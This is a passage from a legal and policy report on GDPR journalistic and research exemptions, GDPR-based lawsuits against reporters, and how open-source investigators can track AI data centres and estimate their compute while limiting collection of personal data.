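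Lexbase had a certificate of constitutional protection for free expression from the Swedish press and broadcasting authority. Under Swedish law, the certificate meant that the GDPR did not apply and ND could bring only criminal or civil claims for defamation. Such claims are hard to win against someone who publishes a genuine court judgment, because a publisher has a defence if the information is true and disclosing it was justified.

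A district court in Attunda, near Stockholm, referred three questions to Luxembourg. The CJEU's *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026), decided on 9 July, answered all of them against the company:

1. **May a country create exemptions for other purposes?** No. The first paragraph of Article 85 requires countries to reconcile the two rights but does not mention exemptions. The second paragraph lists the four purposes exhaustively. The Court reasoned that only these kinds of expression justify such large departures from the GDPR, because of their role in a democratic society.
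2. **May national law leave someone with only a defamation claim?** No. Chapter VIII is missing from the list of chapters that exemptions may cover. Countries can set the procedure for using its remedies but cannot add conditions of substance.
3. **Is selling online access to unedited convictions journalism?** Not unless the seller meets the Court's conditions for journalistic work.

The Court took these conditions mainly from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. The purpose must be to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. The publisher must edit or adapt the material, or at least follow an editorial policy when releasing it. The publisher must also verify the facts and comply with the profession's ethical rules.

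Lexbase did not appear to meet the conditions on editing and ethics, though the Swedish court has to confirm this. The Court accepted that journalists might find the convictions useful, but this would have made the service journalistic only if the company had intended the documents exclusively for journalism. In fact, anyone could buy them. Charging money did not in itself rule out the exemption, nor did the fact that the data concerned crimes.

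In a part of the judgment that helps investigators, the CJEU held that "journalistic purposes" include the work needed before publication, and that this covers personal data in material a journalist gathers but decides not to use. A reporter who checks ten officials and names one can therefore rely on the exemption for all ten.

Under the second answer, journalists still don't have to follow every GDPR rule. Someone named in an article can always complain to the regulator or sue, but the claim should fail if national law has validly exempted the journalist from the relevant duty.

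### How far the judgment reaches

The Court ruled only on paid access to criminal convictions, but its conditions are general. ICTRecht's *Case Law Blog Data & Privacy* (2026), a Dutch legal commentary, concludes that anyone who republishes land registry data or other public records without editorial work will struggle to claim the exemption, though ICTRecht expects traditional news media to qualify as before. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, says people-search services and firms that add personal details to business databases risk damages claims. Both are probably right about companies that copy records in bulk, since the Court's reasoning does not depend on the records being convictions.

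Swedish authorities have already applied the ruling to others. In November 2026, the data-protection regulator, IMY, reprimanded Lexbase and three other search services, Krimfup, MrKoll and Upplysning, and told them that they must comply with the GDPR despite their certificates (Karpmyr, 2026, *IMY*). A Swedish appeal court also cited the judgment when it refused to give a news agency documents from the prosecution service (Kindbom, 2026, *Nyhetsbyrå nekas få ut handlingar*). The ruling may therefore affect what reporters can obtain as well as what companies can sell. ND's own claim returned to the district court in October (Eriksson, 2026, *Efter förhandsavgörandet*).

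The ruling's implications for amateurs are less clear. The judgment does not discuss *Buivids*, and an amateur who films in a police station on his phone has no editor and may never have read a code of ethics. On a strict reading, he would need to belong to an organisation that enforces such a code. A more generous reading would only require him to follow one voluntarily, and it fits better with the GDPR's instruction to interpret journalism broadly.

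An independent investigator can prepare for either reading by publicly adopting an existing code, such as SPJ's, and recording how they verified each claim and why they included each person. Voluntary codes have some legal importance because an investigator who ignores them may lose the exemption.

### The UK's three conditions

The July judgment does not bind courts in the UK, though they may take it into account. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 covers the same four purposes as Article 85. A journalist must meet three conditions:

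- They are processing the data with a view to publishing journalistic material.
- They reasonably believe that publication would be in the public interest.
- They reasonably believe that complying with a particular duty would be incompatible with journalism.

A journalist has to apply the last condition to each duty separately. A reporter investigating a minister's offshore company could reasonably believe that notifying the minister in the first week would ruin the story. Refusing to correct a wrong birth date after publication would be harder to justify. The exemption never removes the duty to keep data secure.

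The Act also requires journalists to consider the BBC's editorial guidelines, the broadcasting regulator's code or the newspaper industry's code, where relevant. An investigator who writes a confidential report for one client would fail the first condition, however strong the public interest. A reporter who intended to publish but later dropped the story could still meet it.

### Academic expression and research

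Academics can use two parts of the GDPR. Article 85 gives academic expression the same status as journalism, so national law can exempt it from most duties. Article 89, which covers scientific and historical research and statistics, offers less. It allows EU or national law to limit people's rights to see their data, correct it, restrict its use and object to it, but only where those rights would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

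In return, researchers must have safeguards, such as collecting as little data as possible and replacing names with codes where the study allows it. Other articles let them reuse data collected for a different purpose and keep it longer. They can also refuse to erase data if erasing it would seriously impair the research. But they still need a legal basis for processing the data.

Neither article requires a university post, so a think tank could use both. The line between academic expression and research is unclear. The CJEU extended journalism to include work done before publication, and the same reasoning could extend academic expression to cover an entire study. But that would leave Article 89 with little to regulate, so courts have a reason to resist that reading.

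In practice, the choice depends on whether the results name anyone. A study that reports how many accounts spread a rumour can usually comply with Article 89, but one that names the ten people who started it will probably need Article 85. UK law similarly lets researchers refuse people access to data about themselves only if the published results identify nobody. Calling work "research" isn't enough without the safeguards, as EU DisinfoLab found when the Belgian regulator rejected its research defence.

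### An article, a database and a data feed

The NGO in Lyon that suspects a shipping company of breaking an arms embargo could publish its findings in several ways.

Suppose the NGO publishes an article that names a captain who switched off his ship's tracking signal, explains how the NGO matched satellite images to port records, and includes his reply. This meets all the Court's conditions if the NGO follows an ethical code. The exemption would also cover the researcher's notes on crew members whom the article doesn't mention. But French law limits its journalism exemption to people who practise journalism professionally, so the NGO might have to rely on academic expression or argue that the French rule is too narrow after *Buivids*. The NGO should leave out its raw spreadsheet, because publishing the names of 200 sailors would need a separate justification.

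**A free searchable database of named people.** Making a database free does not fix Lexbase's mistake, which was how it selected people for inclusion, not that it charged money. If the NGO lists 40 captains, with a checked account of what each did and a way to request corrections, it can argue that the database is a long article in another format. If it copies 30,000 profiles and lets users search them by name, it has probably built a directory.

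A database that counts as journalism is exempt from a particular duty only if the exemption is justified. The CJEU said that courts deciding this should consider how sensitive the data is, how many people can see it and on what terms. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (September 2026) held that Latvia could not put shareholders' personal data online for anyone to download without conditions, although transparency was a legitimate aim. That case concerned a state register, not journalism, but a court could have similar doubts about an NGO's database.

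**A paid data feed.** The exemption is unlikely to apply if the NGO sells daily updates on named crew members to insurers and banks, because the buyers use the data for their own decisions and the public learns nothing. A feed sold only to newsrooms is more likely to qualify, because the Court left room for documents intended exclusively for journalism. The Swedish news agency Siren supplies material to newspapers and broadcasters in this way. It also runs a database that includes convictions, and it went to the Swedish Supreme Court (2025) to challenge restrictions on the court documents it wanted.

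The exemption applies to a use of data, not to an organisation, so the article's exemption does not cover the NGO's feed, even if both come from the same spreadsheet. A simpler solution is to sell ship movements that identify no crew member, since these need no exemption. A feed that lists data centres and their estimated chip counts would not need one either.

### Data-protection claims against reporters

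Press-freedom groups argue that powerful people use the GDPR to suppress accurate reporting, in what they call strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs). A reporter can usually win a defamation case by proving that the story is true, but a claimant in a data-protection case can accept every fact and still object that the reporter lacked a legal basis or failed to send a notice.

In November 2018, the Romanian investigative outlet RISE Project posted documents on Facebook about Tel Drum, a road-building company, and Liviu Dragnea, the leader of the governing party. Dragnea denied any connection with the company, according to the press-freedom group CPJ (2019). A few days later, the data-protection regulator sent RISE a letter, which appears in OCCRP's *English Translation of the Letter from the Romanian Data Protection Authority* (2018). The regulator asked where the data came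 from, how RISE stored it, whether the devices were encrypted, what else RISE held on the same people and how it had informed them. RISE had ten days to answer or face fines of up to about €644 a day. The regulator also cited the GDPR's maximum fine of €20 million.

ANSPDCP replied that it was an independent body and had sent a standard request in response to an individual's complaint. The posts contained data about private people as well as public figures. ANSPDCP also argued that its question about the source did not threaten journalists' professional secrecy, because RISE had already written that the documents came from a suitcase found in the countryside.

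The regulator was entitled to look into a complaint, but that is a weak defence of its letter. A full answer could have identified the person who found the suitcase. The regulator did not mention Romania's exemption for journalism in its letter, although that exemption can also cover the GDPR chapter on regulators' powers. It should have considered whether the exemption applied before demanding a reporter's source.

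The Hungarian litigation has lasted much longer. The owners of Hell Energy, a drinks company, objected when *Forbes Hungary* put them on its lists of the country's richest people and largest family businesses. The magazine had estimated their wealth from public company records, and the owners did not dispute the facts in their suit, according to the press-freedom group IPI. In 2020, a court ordered the magazine to recall an issue.

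Perczel (2025), in *Must cases be unfounded to qualify as SLAPPs?*, reports that an interim order stopped *Forbes* from publishing anything about the family for more than four years. Perczel works for the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, which helped defend the magazine. Media Defence's *Hungary*, an interview with the union's lawyers, reports more than 30 proceedings in 10 cases since 2019, including one over the magazine's reporting on the litigation.

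The lawyers' main complaint is that the Hungarian regulator, NAIH, required reporters to notify each person individually and in advance. Perczel argues that this duty would not have applied if NAIH had accepted public interest as the legal basis. That seems wrong, because Article 14 requires notice whatever the legal basis. A better argument is that NAIH should have applied Article 14's exception for cases where giving notice would seriously impair the work.

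Hungarian regulators and courts ruled partly for *Forbes* and partly for the wealthy people who brought complaints against it. In one decision on the *Forbes* lists, which does not name the complainants, NAIH (2020) fined the publisher 2.5 million forints for giving poor notice and not balancing the interests adequately, but refused to order it to erase their data. In the Hell Energy owners' civil case, the courts held that *Forbes* had a legitimate interest in publishing. The supreme court noted that the magazine used only business data and had sent the family its method before publication and invited corrections. But *Forbes* had failed to explain its legal basis properly and had left a request for access unanswered.

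The owners took the case to Hungary's Constitutional Court, the Alkotmánybíróság (2026), which rejected their complaint in March. They argued that state support for a company does not turn its owners' relatives into public figures. They had never given interviews or backed a party, and said they did not own the company at the time. They also argued that the list served readers' appetite for gossip. That objection is reasonable for some rich lists, but weaker where a family business has received public money.

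*Forbes* therefore won on the central question, but only after being unable to publish for years. The EU's directive against SLAPPs may not help in such cases. It covers cross-border disputes and, on Perczel's reading, only claims that are at least partly unfounded. A claimant who can show one missed notice has a partly valid claim.

Some limited evidence points to a wider problem. A brief by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe cites a 2025 survey of SLAPPs that found 15 cases relying on the GDPR. Such a count misses stories that editors dropped because they feared a lawsuit. The brief also describes a Polish case in which the head of the state broadcaster complained that the news site Onet had reported on his travel after a positive COVID-19 test. The regulator refused to intervene because the site had used the information for journalism.

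Hungarian courts have started to give the press more protection. In a case about the weekly *Magyar Narancs*, the Budapest Court of Appeal rejected interpretations of data protection rights that conflict with the press's role in a democracy. Media Defence reports that NAIH's reasoning has improved. The European Court of Human Rights is considering the order against *Forbes*, and in February 2026 it asked the Hungarian government to respond.

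After *Legal Newsdesk Sweden*, a country cannot stop these cases by barring wealthy people from using the GDPR's remedies, which ND also needed against Lexbase. It can write a clear exemption from duties such as advance notice, so that courts can dismiss weak claims early, but Hungary has not yet done so. The civil liberties groups also want a cap on fines for public-interest journalism. That would probably require changing the GDPR itself, because countries cannot make exemptions from Chapter VIII, which contains the rules on fines.

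## Do rules written for investigating abuses fit the monitoring of AI compute?

The rules only partly fit. The Berkeley Protocol's advice on recording, preserving and checking material works for almost any subject, but its limits on collection depend on the investigation's purpose, which comes from an alleged crime. People who monitor AI compute, the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, seldom start with an alleged crime. Most data centres are lawful, most belong to companies, and investigators may watch them for years. People's names still appear in permits, company registers and social media posts, and data-protection law applies to them as in any other inquiry.

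### Who tracks AI compute?

A compute investigator is anyone outside government who uses open sources to estimate where AI compute is, how much there is and who controls it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the non-profit group built its database of large AI data centres to help the public, researchers, policymakers and investors understand the scale of construction. At its launch in November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the world's AI compute. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.)

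Coverage has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists 86 sites with 44% of global compute on 16 September 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI now lists 99 sites, mostly in the United States, with a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice New York City's peak demand.

Epoch's staff learn of sites from news reports, company announcements, other databases and social media posts. They then study satellite images, company statements and the air pollution permits that data centres usually need for their backup generators. Sometimes they also use video and thermal images from drones. These sources reveal less about who rents the chips inside, which is often secret. Since September 2026, the group has also estimated how much compute five leading developers use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing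 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, an Epoch researcher says that insiders have plenty of proprietary data while many other people have none.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has compared companies' claims with satellite images. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. But FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that builders were still laying the foundations that month and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The report's author had also worked on Epoch's database, so the two projects are not fully independent.

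SemiAnalysis, a research firm, uses satellite images too, but it sells its model to companies, so outsiders can't check it. The Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) maps the compute commitments of one developer, Anthropic, and estimates that the company could emit 32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2028. A University of Virginia tracker, which Cole (2026) describes in *New U.S. Data Center Ecosystem Tracker Brings AI Infrastructure Into View*, shows American data centres alongside energy, water and land use. Reporters and local groups also find things that the databases miss. Epoch first heard about Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*.

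### Checking an international agreement

Several researchers have proposed international agreements to limit AI development, under which inspectors would need to know where the chips are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that countries move their AI chips into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues expect compliance to be easy to verify for large data centres, because intelligence agencies probably already know where those are.

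Open sources would let everyone else check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that news reports and social media posts could reveal hidden construction, and that inspectors could then visit the suspect sites. Satellite images could also help, although *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warns that they are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. FAS points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that analyses satellite images for nuclear inspections.

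Facility size seriously limits what satellites can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals and concluded that satellites can reliably find facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Smaller ones have cooling equipment much like that of a hospital or hotel. The figure rests on a single analysis, and a government might do better. But the draft by Scher and colleagues would extend monitoring to clusters of as few as 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller. Epoch's growing coverage doesn't close this gap, because the group prioritizes the largest sites.

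To find small clusters, investigators would have to rely more on sales records, whistleblowers and other information from or about people. Enforcing an agreement with a lower threshold therefore depends more on watching people, which makes the rules on personal data more important. Two of the eight proposals include monitoring where AI researchers work. The review by Koopmanschap and Barten covers technical feasibility but not legal barriers, while *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) counts privacy concerns as a drawback when ranking the 28 measures it catalogues.

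These agreements are still proposals. If one came into force, an undeclared data centre would be an alleged violation, and the Berkeley Protocol would fit much better. Investigators who hope inspectors will one day use their data have reason to keep hashes and chain-of-custody records now, even though no court is likely to ask for them.

### What is the purpose when nobody is accused?

OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center describe open-source investigations as inquiries into "alleged wrongdoing". They say their guidance can also apply to other investigations, but much of it is harder to use without an allegation.

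The Protocol's test for data minimisation depends on the stated purpose of an investigation. If someone has burned down a school, the crime determines which facts matter and when the work is finished, and its seriousness may justify some intrusion into a suspect's private life. Anyone can state "understanding the growth of AI" as a purpose, but it sets almost no limits. Nearly every fact about a data centre is relevant to it, the work has no end point, and there is no wrongdoing to justify reading an engineer's posts about their family.

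A compute investigator can apply the test by listing the facts they need about each site, such as its location, owner, power capacity, likely chips and opening date. They can then leave anything that doesn't help establish one of those facts out of the database. Epoch already has similar limits, although it adopted them to focus its work, not to protect privacy. With some exceptions, it covers only data centres that opened in 2024 or later, and adds planned sites only once construction has started.

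Some compute work does begin with an allegation. In Memphis, residents objected to the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre. According to FAS, the company had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 in April 2025. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. FAS calls the 35 turbines a clear violation. The photographs prove how many turbines there were, but whether each one needed a permit is a legal question, so an investigator should give the company a chance to respond.

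The Ajman case is closer to ordinary compute work. Khazna's announcement was probably premature, unless the company meant something unusual by "steel structures", but nobody has suggested that Khazna broke the law. An investigator can report the discrepancy without treating the company as a suspect. If the investigator later suspected smuggling at the site, they should open a separate file with its own question, so that the suspicion doesn't become an excuse to collect more information about everyone who works there.

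Compute investigators also watch the same places for much longer than most war crimes teams do. The Protocol's fixed-list method of monitoring works well for buildings. The warning about persistent monitoring concerns only individuals, so it applies to following an electrician's account for two years but not to buying a new image of a substation every month. Epoch's use of Elon Musk's posts about xAI's data centres is easier to justify because Musk is speaking publicly about a company he runs.

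A war crimes team can review its files when a case closes, but a compute database may never close, so the team running it needs to set its own dates for deleting material. It could, for example, stop following a builder's account when the building opens.

### Is manual collection still better than bulk?

The Protocol favours choosing items by hand, mainly to protect people's privacy and to spare lawyers from searching a huge archive. Neither reason applies much to satellite images. At 30 centimetres per pixel, an analyst can count the fans on a cooling unit, but a person takes up only a pixel or two.

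Choosing by hand can also bias the results. If investigators look only at places that have been in the news, they will miss obscure sites and underestimate the compute in countries where the press reports less. To estimate a region's compute, they must also search areas that turn out to have none. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of a large part of the county. They noticed freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Collecting more images than they eventually needed made the search more objective.

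Permits need more care. Epoch often uses AI tools to search local governments' permit databases. A tool that downloaded every building permit in a county would also collect the names, addresses and phone numbers of people extending their homes. A team could instead tell the tool to save only permits for large generators, and to copy the capacity figures but not the contact details.

Bulk collection of workers' profiles is the hardest practice to defend. A company's 2,000 employees may together reveal a lot about its chips, but the investigator would have to store all 2,000 job histories to find the few useful posts.

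### Residents, dignity and inclusivity

The Protocol's principle of dignity covers everyone affected, but investigators monitoring AI compute can easily overlook those people. The material they review rarely shows a victim, and their main subject is a company, which has a reputation and trade secrets but no private life.

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) mainly estimates its capacity, but also reports that satellite images show demolished villages where data centres now stand. A database that records only dates and megawatts would have listed this as "site clearing". The images don't show whether the villagers agreed to leave or what they received, so an investigator with no other source should say only that the villages are gone.

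Inclusivity affects what investigators choose to measure. An analyst who wants to compare countries needs a figure in H100-equivalents, while a neighbour in Memphis may care more about how many turbines are running and what they emit. The same image can help both, because an investigator who is already counting cooling units could record turbines and the distance to the nearest homes with little extra work. Residents will still benefit unevenly, because some local governments publish their permits online and others don't.

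A drone filming a data centre's cooling equipment may also record neighbours, their gardens and their cars. They are irrelevant to the investigation, so the investigator should crop them out before storing the footage.

### Whose personal data is left?

Even with these limits, compute investigators come across people in their work. Officials and company managers sign permits, and landowners appear in sale records. Workers post photographs from inside the buildings, sometimes in breach of their contracts. Some investigators also look for people who smuggle AI chips to countries where export controls forbid their sale.

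Investigators come across directors and owners when a developer buys land through a shell company, one with no real business of its own. To find out who is behind the company, they may look for its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. This has become harder in the EU since the Court of Justice's November 2022 ruling in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*.

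A 2018 directive against money laundering had required member states to show any member of the public beneficial owners' details, including each owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake. The Court struck down this requirement because it seriously interfered with privacy and was not strictly necessary to fight money laundering. It reasoned that an unlimited number of people could use the data to profile an owner's wealth and investments, and that the owner could do little once others had copied it. The European Commission had argued that it was difficult to limit access to people with a "legitimate interest" because the term was hard to define. The Court replied that this did not justify giving everybody access, and said that the press and civil society groups working against money laundering do have such an interest.

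Luxembourg, the Netherlands and other countries quickly closed their registers to the public. A 2024 directive restored access for people with a legitimate interest. It presumes that journalists, NGOs and academics have such an interest if their work relates to money laundering, the crimes behind it or terrorist financing. Member states had until July 2026 to put these rules into national law.

The new system suits some compute investigators better than others. A reporter tracing the money behind a chip-smuggling ring has a good claim, at least if the smuggling breaks European law. A researcher who only wants to know which technology company is behind a lawful data centre has a weak claim, as does an analyst who sells reports to private clients.

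The researcher may not need the register if the real owner is a large company, because its name is more likely to appear in annual accounts, permits or tax agreements with local governments than in a record of individual owners. Epoch, for example, used a tax agreement to learn about a Texas data centre built by the developer Crusoe. A researcher who starts with these documents can often identify the corporation without collecting anyone's date of birth or nationality. Directors' names are also still available in ordinary company registers.

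### A permit officer

Suppose an NGO in Dublin keeps a database of European data centres and downloads a permit for one site's backup generators. The permit includes the name, phone number and signature of the official who approved it. These are personal data, even though the official signed in a public role, and the NGO is the data controller.

The NGO can rely on legitimate interests to process the permit, because estimating a site's capacity is a lawful aim. But a database column for the official's name would fail the necessity test, since the permit number and generator capacities are enough. The NGO may still want an unaltered copy of the permit so it can defend its estimate if the agency takes the document offline. It can keep that copy in a restricted archive and publish a version without the name.

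The balance of interests also favours leaving the name out. The official expects applicants and neighbours to see the name on the permit, but probably doesn't expect it to appear in a searchable list of people who approved AI data centres. Such a list could attract abuse. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area.

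If the names appear only in archived permits, the NGO can argue that notifying every official would take disproportionate effort, and publish a general privacy notice instead. This argument would be weaker if the NGO had deliberately compiled a list of 30 officials, because emailing 30 people takes little effort.

The answer changes if a reporter discovers that the official's husband works for the developer, because the name is then relevant to a possible conflict of interest. The reporter needs evidence for that allegation and should ask the official to respond. If the alleged conduct amounts to a crime, Article 10 of the GDPR, on criminal offences, also applies.

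### A suspected chip smuggler

Suppose the same NGO buys lawful customs data and finds that a trader in Rotterdam imported 400 servers with restricted AI chips and sent them on to a company in a third country. The company register names the trader as the sole director.

The NGO can replace the trader's name and company with a code if it only wants to estimate how many chips reached the third country. It needs the name if it wants to show who organised the shipments.

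In the second case, the NGO needs both legitimate interests and, under Article 10, authorisation in EU or national law, even if the trader advertised the servers openly on social media. Renaming the file "traders of interest" is unlikely to remove the need for authorisation if the NGO lists people only because it suspects them of smuggling.

The exemption for journalism is the NGO's best option if its work meets the Court of Justice's conditions and national law extends the exemption to Article 10. A confidential report for a chip manufacturer would not qualify, even if it contained the same evidence.

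The NGO can delay notifying the trader if a warning might prompt him to move the servers. It should save his advertisements before asking for his response. If the evidence turns out to be weak, it should delete his file or restrict access to it, and record why. It could also pass its findings to the customs authorities, since the GDPR's preamble treats reporting a possible crime in an individual case as a legitimate interest.

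The NGO must also say which law it thinks the trader broke. American export rules may forbid a sale that Dutch law allows. Calling the trader a "smuggler" would then be misleading, and possibly defamatory. If the evidence supports it, the NGO could accurately write that the trader "exported chips that US rules restrict."

### Strict about people, looser about buildings

The Protocol's rule on minimisation could therefore be strict for information about people and looser for buildings and equipment. In practice, this might mean:

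| Material | How to collect it | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In bulk where a survey needs it | The full archive |
| Permits and tax agreements | For relevant sites only | Figures in the database, names only in a restricted copy |
| Drone footage | Of the site only | A version without homes, cars or people |
| Company and land registers | One company or plot at a time | Company names, and people's names only if the question requires them |
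| Workers' posts | By hand | What the post shows about the site, with the author's identity restricted |
| Evidence about suspected smugglers | In a separate case file | Names, if there is a legal basis, with a date for review |

The main objection is that data about a site can also identify people. A plot number may lead to the farmer who sold the land, and a small company's registered office may be its director's home. If a small facility is run by three technicians, a note about "the night engineer" describes one person. The mosaic effect applies here too, since a reader could combine any of these facts with a staff page or land register.

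The objection is stronger for small sites, because the address of a few servers in a rented office may identify the person who runs them, while the number of transformers at a data centre with hundreds of workers reveals nothing about any individual worker. Investigators would have to look for these small clusters under an agreement with a very low threshold.

An investigator should therefore not assume that a record is safe because it describes a building. Before adding it, they can check whether an ordinary search would lead from the record to a particular person. If it would, they should apply the strict rule. Permits are still difficult, because a link that lets readers check a capacity estimate also leads them to the official's name. Publishing the permit number without the link is a reasonable compromise, since readers can still ask the agency for the document.

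## How should estimates of AI compute be proved, qualified and corrected?

An estimate of AI compute should come with a range, the assumptions behind it and a dated record of any changes. The Berkeley Protocol's checks on source, file and content can establish that a satellite image is genuine and shows the right building, but not how many chips are inside. Investigators have to infer the number in several steps, so an estimate based on a genuine image can still be badly wrong.

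### From fans to chips

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI has published its method for getting from one to the other. Analysts identify the type of cooling in a high-resolution image, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The rest is arithmetic:

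1. IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment, equals the capacity of each cooling unit times the number of units, divided by a "cooling overhead". The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.
2. The number of chips equals IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network around it.
3. H100-equivalents equal the number of chips times each chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations, divided by the H100's speed of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

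Substation capacity provides a separate check on a site's power, because it limits how much electricity the site can take from the grid. Permits for backup generators provide another, although the largest sites increasingly install too little backup to cover their peak demand.

The chips cannot be seen from above, so Epoch sometimes relies on a company's disclosure of what it has installed. More often, it looks at which chips the owner has been acquiring and assumes they go into service about three months after sale. The final figure is also a theoretical peak, so it does not measure how heavily the chips are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but cautions against relying on peak operations alone.

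### Seven cooling towers in Omaha

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gives them a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling overhead should be between 1 and 1.2. The upper figure is Epoch's default ratio of total facility power to IT power for companies like Google. Dividing the capacity by 1.1, as an illustration, gives about 191 MW of IT power.

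The last two steps use Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which estimates that the whole site has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt. If the building has the same mix of chips as the rest of the site, it holds about 161,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch warns that the real cooling capacity could be up to twice or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. It hasn't seen errors that large in practice, and estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the Omaha building, this gives:

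| | Best estimate | Within a factor of 1.4 | Within a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | 210.5 MW | | 105–421 MW |
| IT power | 191 MW | 137–268 MW | 96–383 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 161,000 | 115,000–225,000 | 80,000–321,000 |

A permit makes the first row much less uncertain. It lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. But it doesn't include the number of servers Google has installed, so the other rows remain uncertain.

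The bottom row also depends on the chip mix being right. Suppose the figure of 840 per megawatt has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If both errors were in the same direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 × 1.4, or nearly 2. Independent errors partly cancel out. If they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is 1.4 to the power of √2, or about 1.6, and the building's 80% range becomes roughly 100,000 to 259,000. An investigator who took the power and the chip type from the same press release couldn't use the smaller factor, because the errors might not be independent.

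Guessing the wrong generation of chip can cause a larger error than misjudging the cooling. Epoch expects the Omaha site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by 2028, or nearly 2,300 per megawatt. Someone who measured the site's power perfectly but assumed the wrong chips could therefore be off by a factor of two or more.

### Errors outside the range

These ranges apply only if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. When Epoch first applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The units it had taken for cooling towers were air-cooled condensers. Epoch caught the mistake because the estimate was far too high for a building of that size, but it might not have noticed a similar mistake that gave a plausible estimate.

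An analyst who counted only visible cooling would badly underestimate the compute in Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips.

More sources make an estimate more reliable if they are independent. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Some came from direct reports and others from Epoch's own models. A reader who sees only the 147 MW figure can't tell that it is near the bottom of the range.

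Epoch also has to avoid using its own conclusions as evidence. Its figures for xAI's chips come from its analysis of xAI's data centres, so it can't use those figures to confirm what those data centres contain. Epoch points out this overlap and says it relies only on the independent parts of its chip data.

### Which claims survive?

A claim is fairly safe if it would still be true after the largest plausible error. Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch found only about 350 MW of cooling in a satellite image. Even if the real capacity were twice that, it would be only 700 MW, so Musk's claim was premature. Epoch's finding that Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 is fairly safe by the same test. Even if Horinger had twice the compute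 Epoch estimated and Colossus 2 had half, Horinger would still have less than a third as much.

Rankings are unreliable when the gaps between sites are smaller than the margin of error. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November with 1,037 MW of IT power, Colossus 2 second with 946 MW and Abilene third with 824 MW. The gap between first and third is about 26%, which is smaller than Epoch's usual margin of error, so it would be safer to describe each site as "among the three largest" than to give its exact rank.

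Growth rates are more reliable than either. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch analysis from June 2026, finds that the record for compute at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch expects 80% of its estimates for record-setting sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value, which is less than three months of growth at that rate. If the cooling model made every site look 30% too large, the growth rate would stay the same. However, the trend rests on only ten observations.

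### Ajman and Colossus from above

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) tested what satellite images can show at two sites. For Khazna's data centre in Ajman, FAS compared company announcements with eight images taken between May 2024 and November 2025. Some came from Google Earth and others from the EU's Sentinel-2 satellite, whose free images have pixels ten metres across.

Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before supports this, showing disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. Images contradict the April 2025 announcement about the steel structures. FAS relies mainly on an image taken 18 days before that announcement. Work could have progressed in those 18 days, but later images show workers still covering the foundations with what looks like concrete in late May and June.

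Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025. The April press release gave an optimistic account of the steel but moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. FAS considers this date much more realistic, because most data centres take 18 to 30 months to build.

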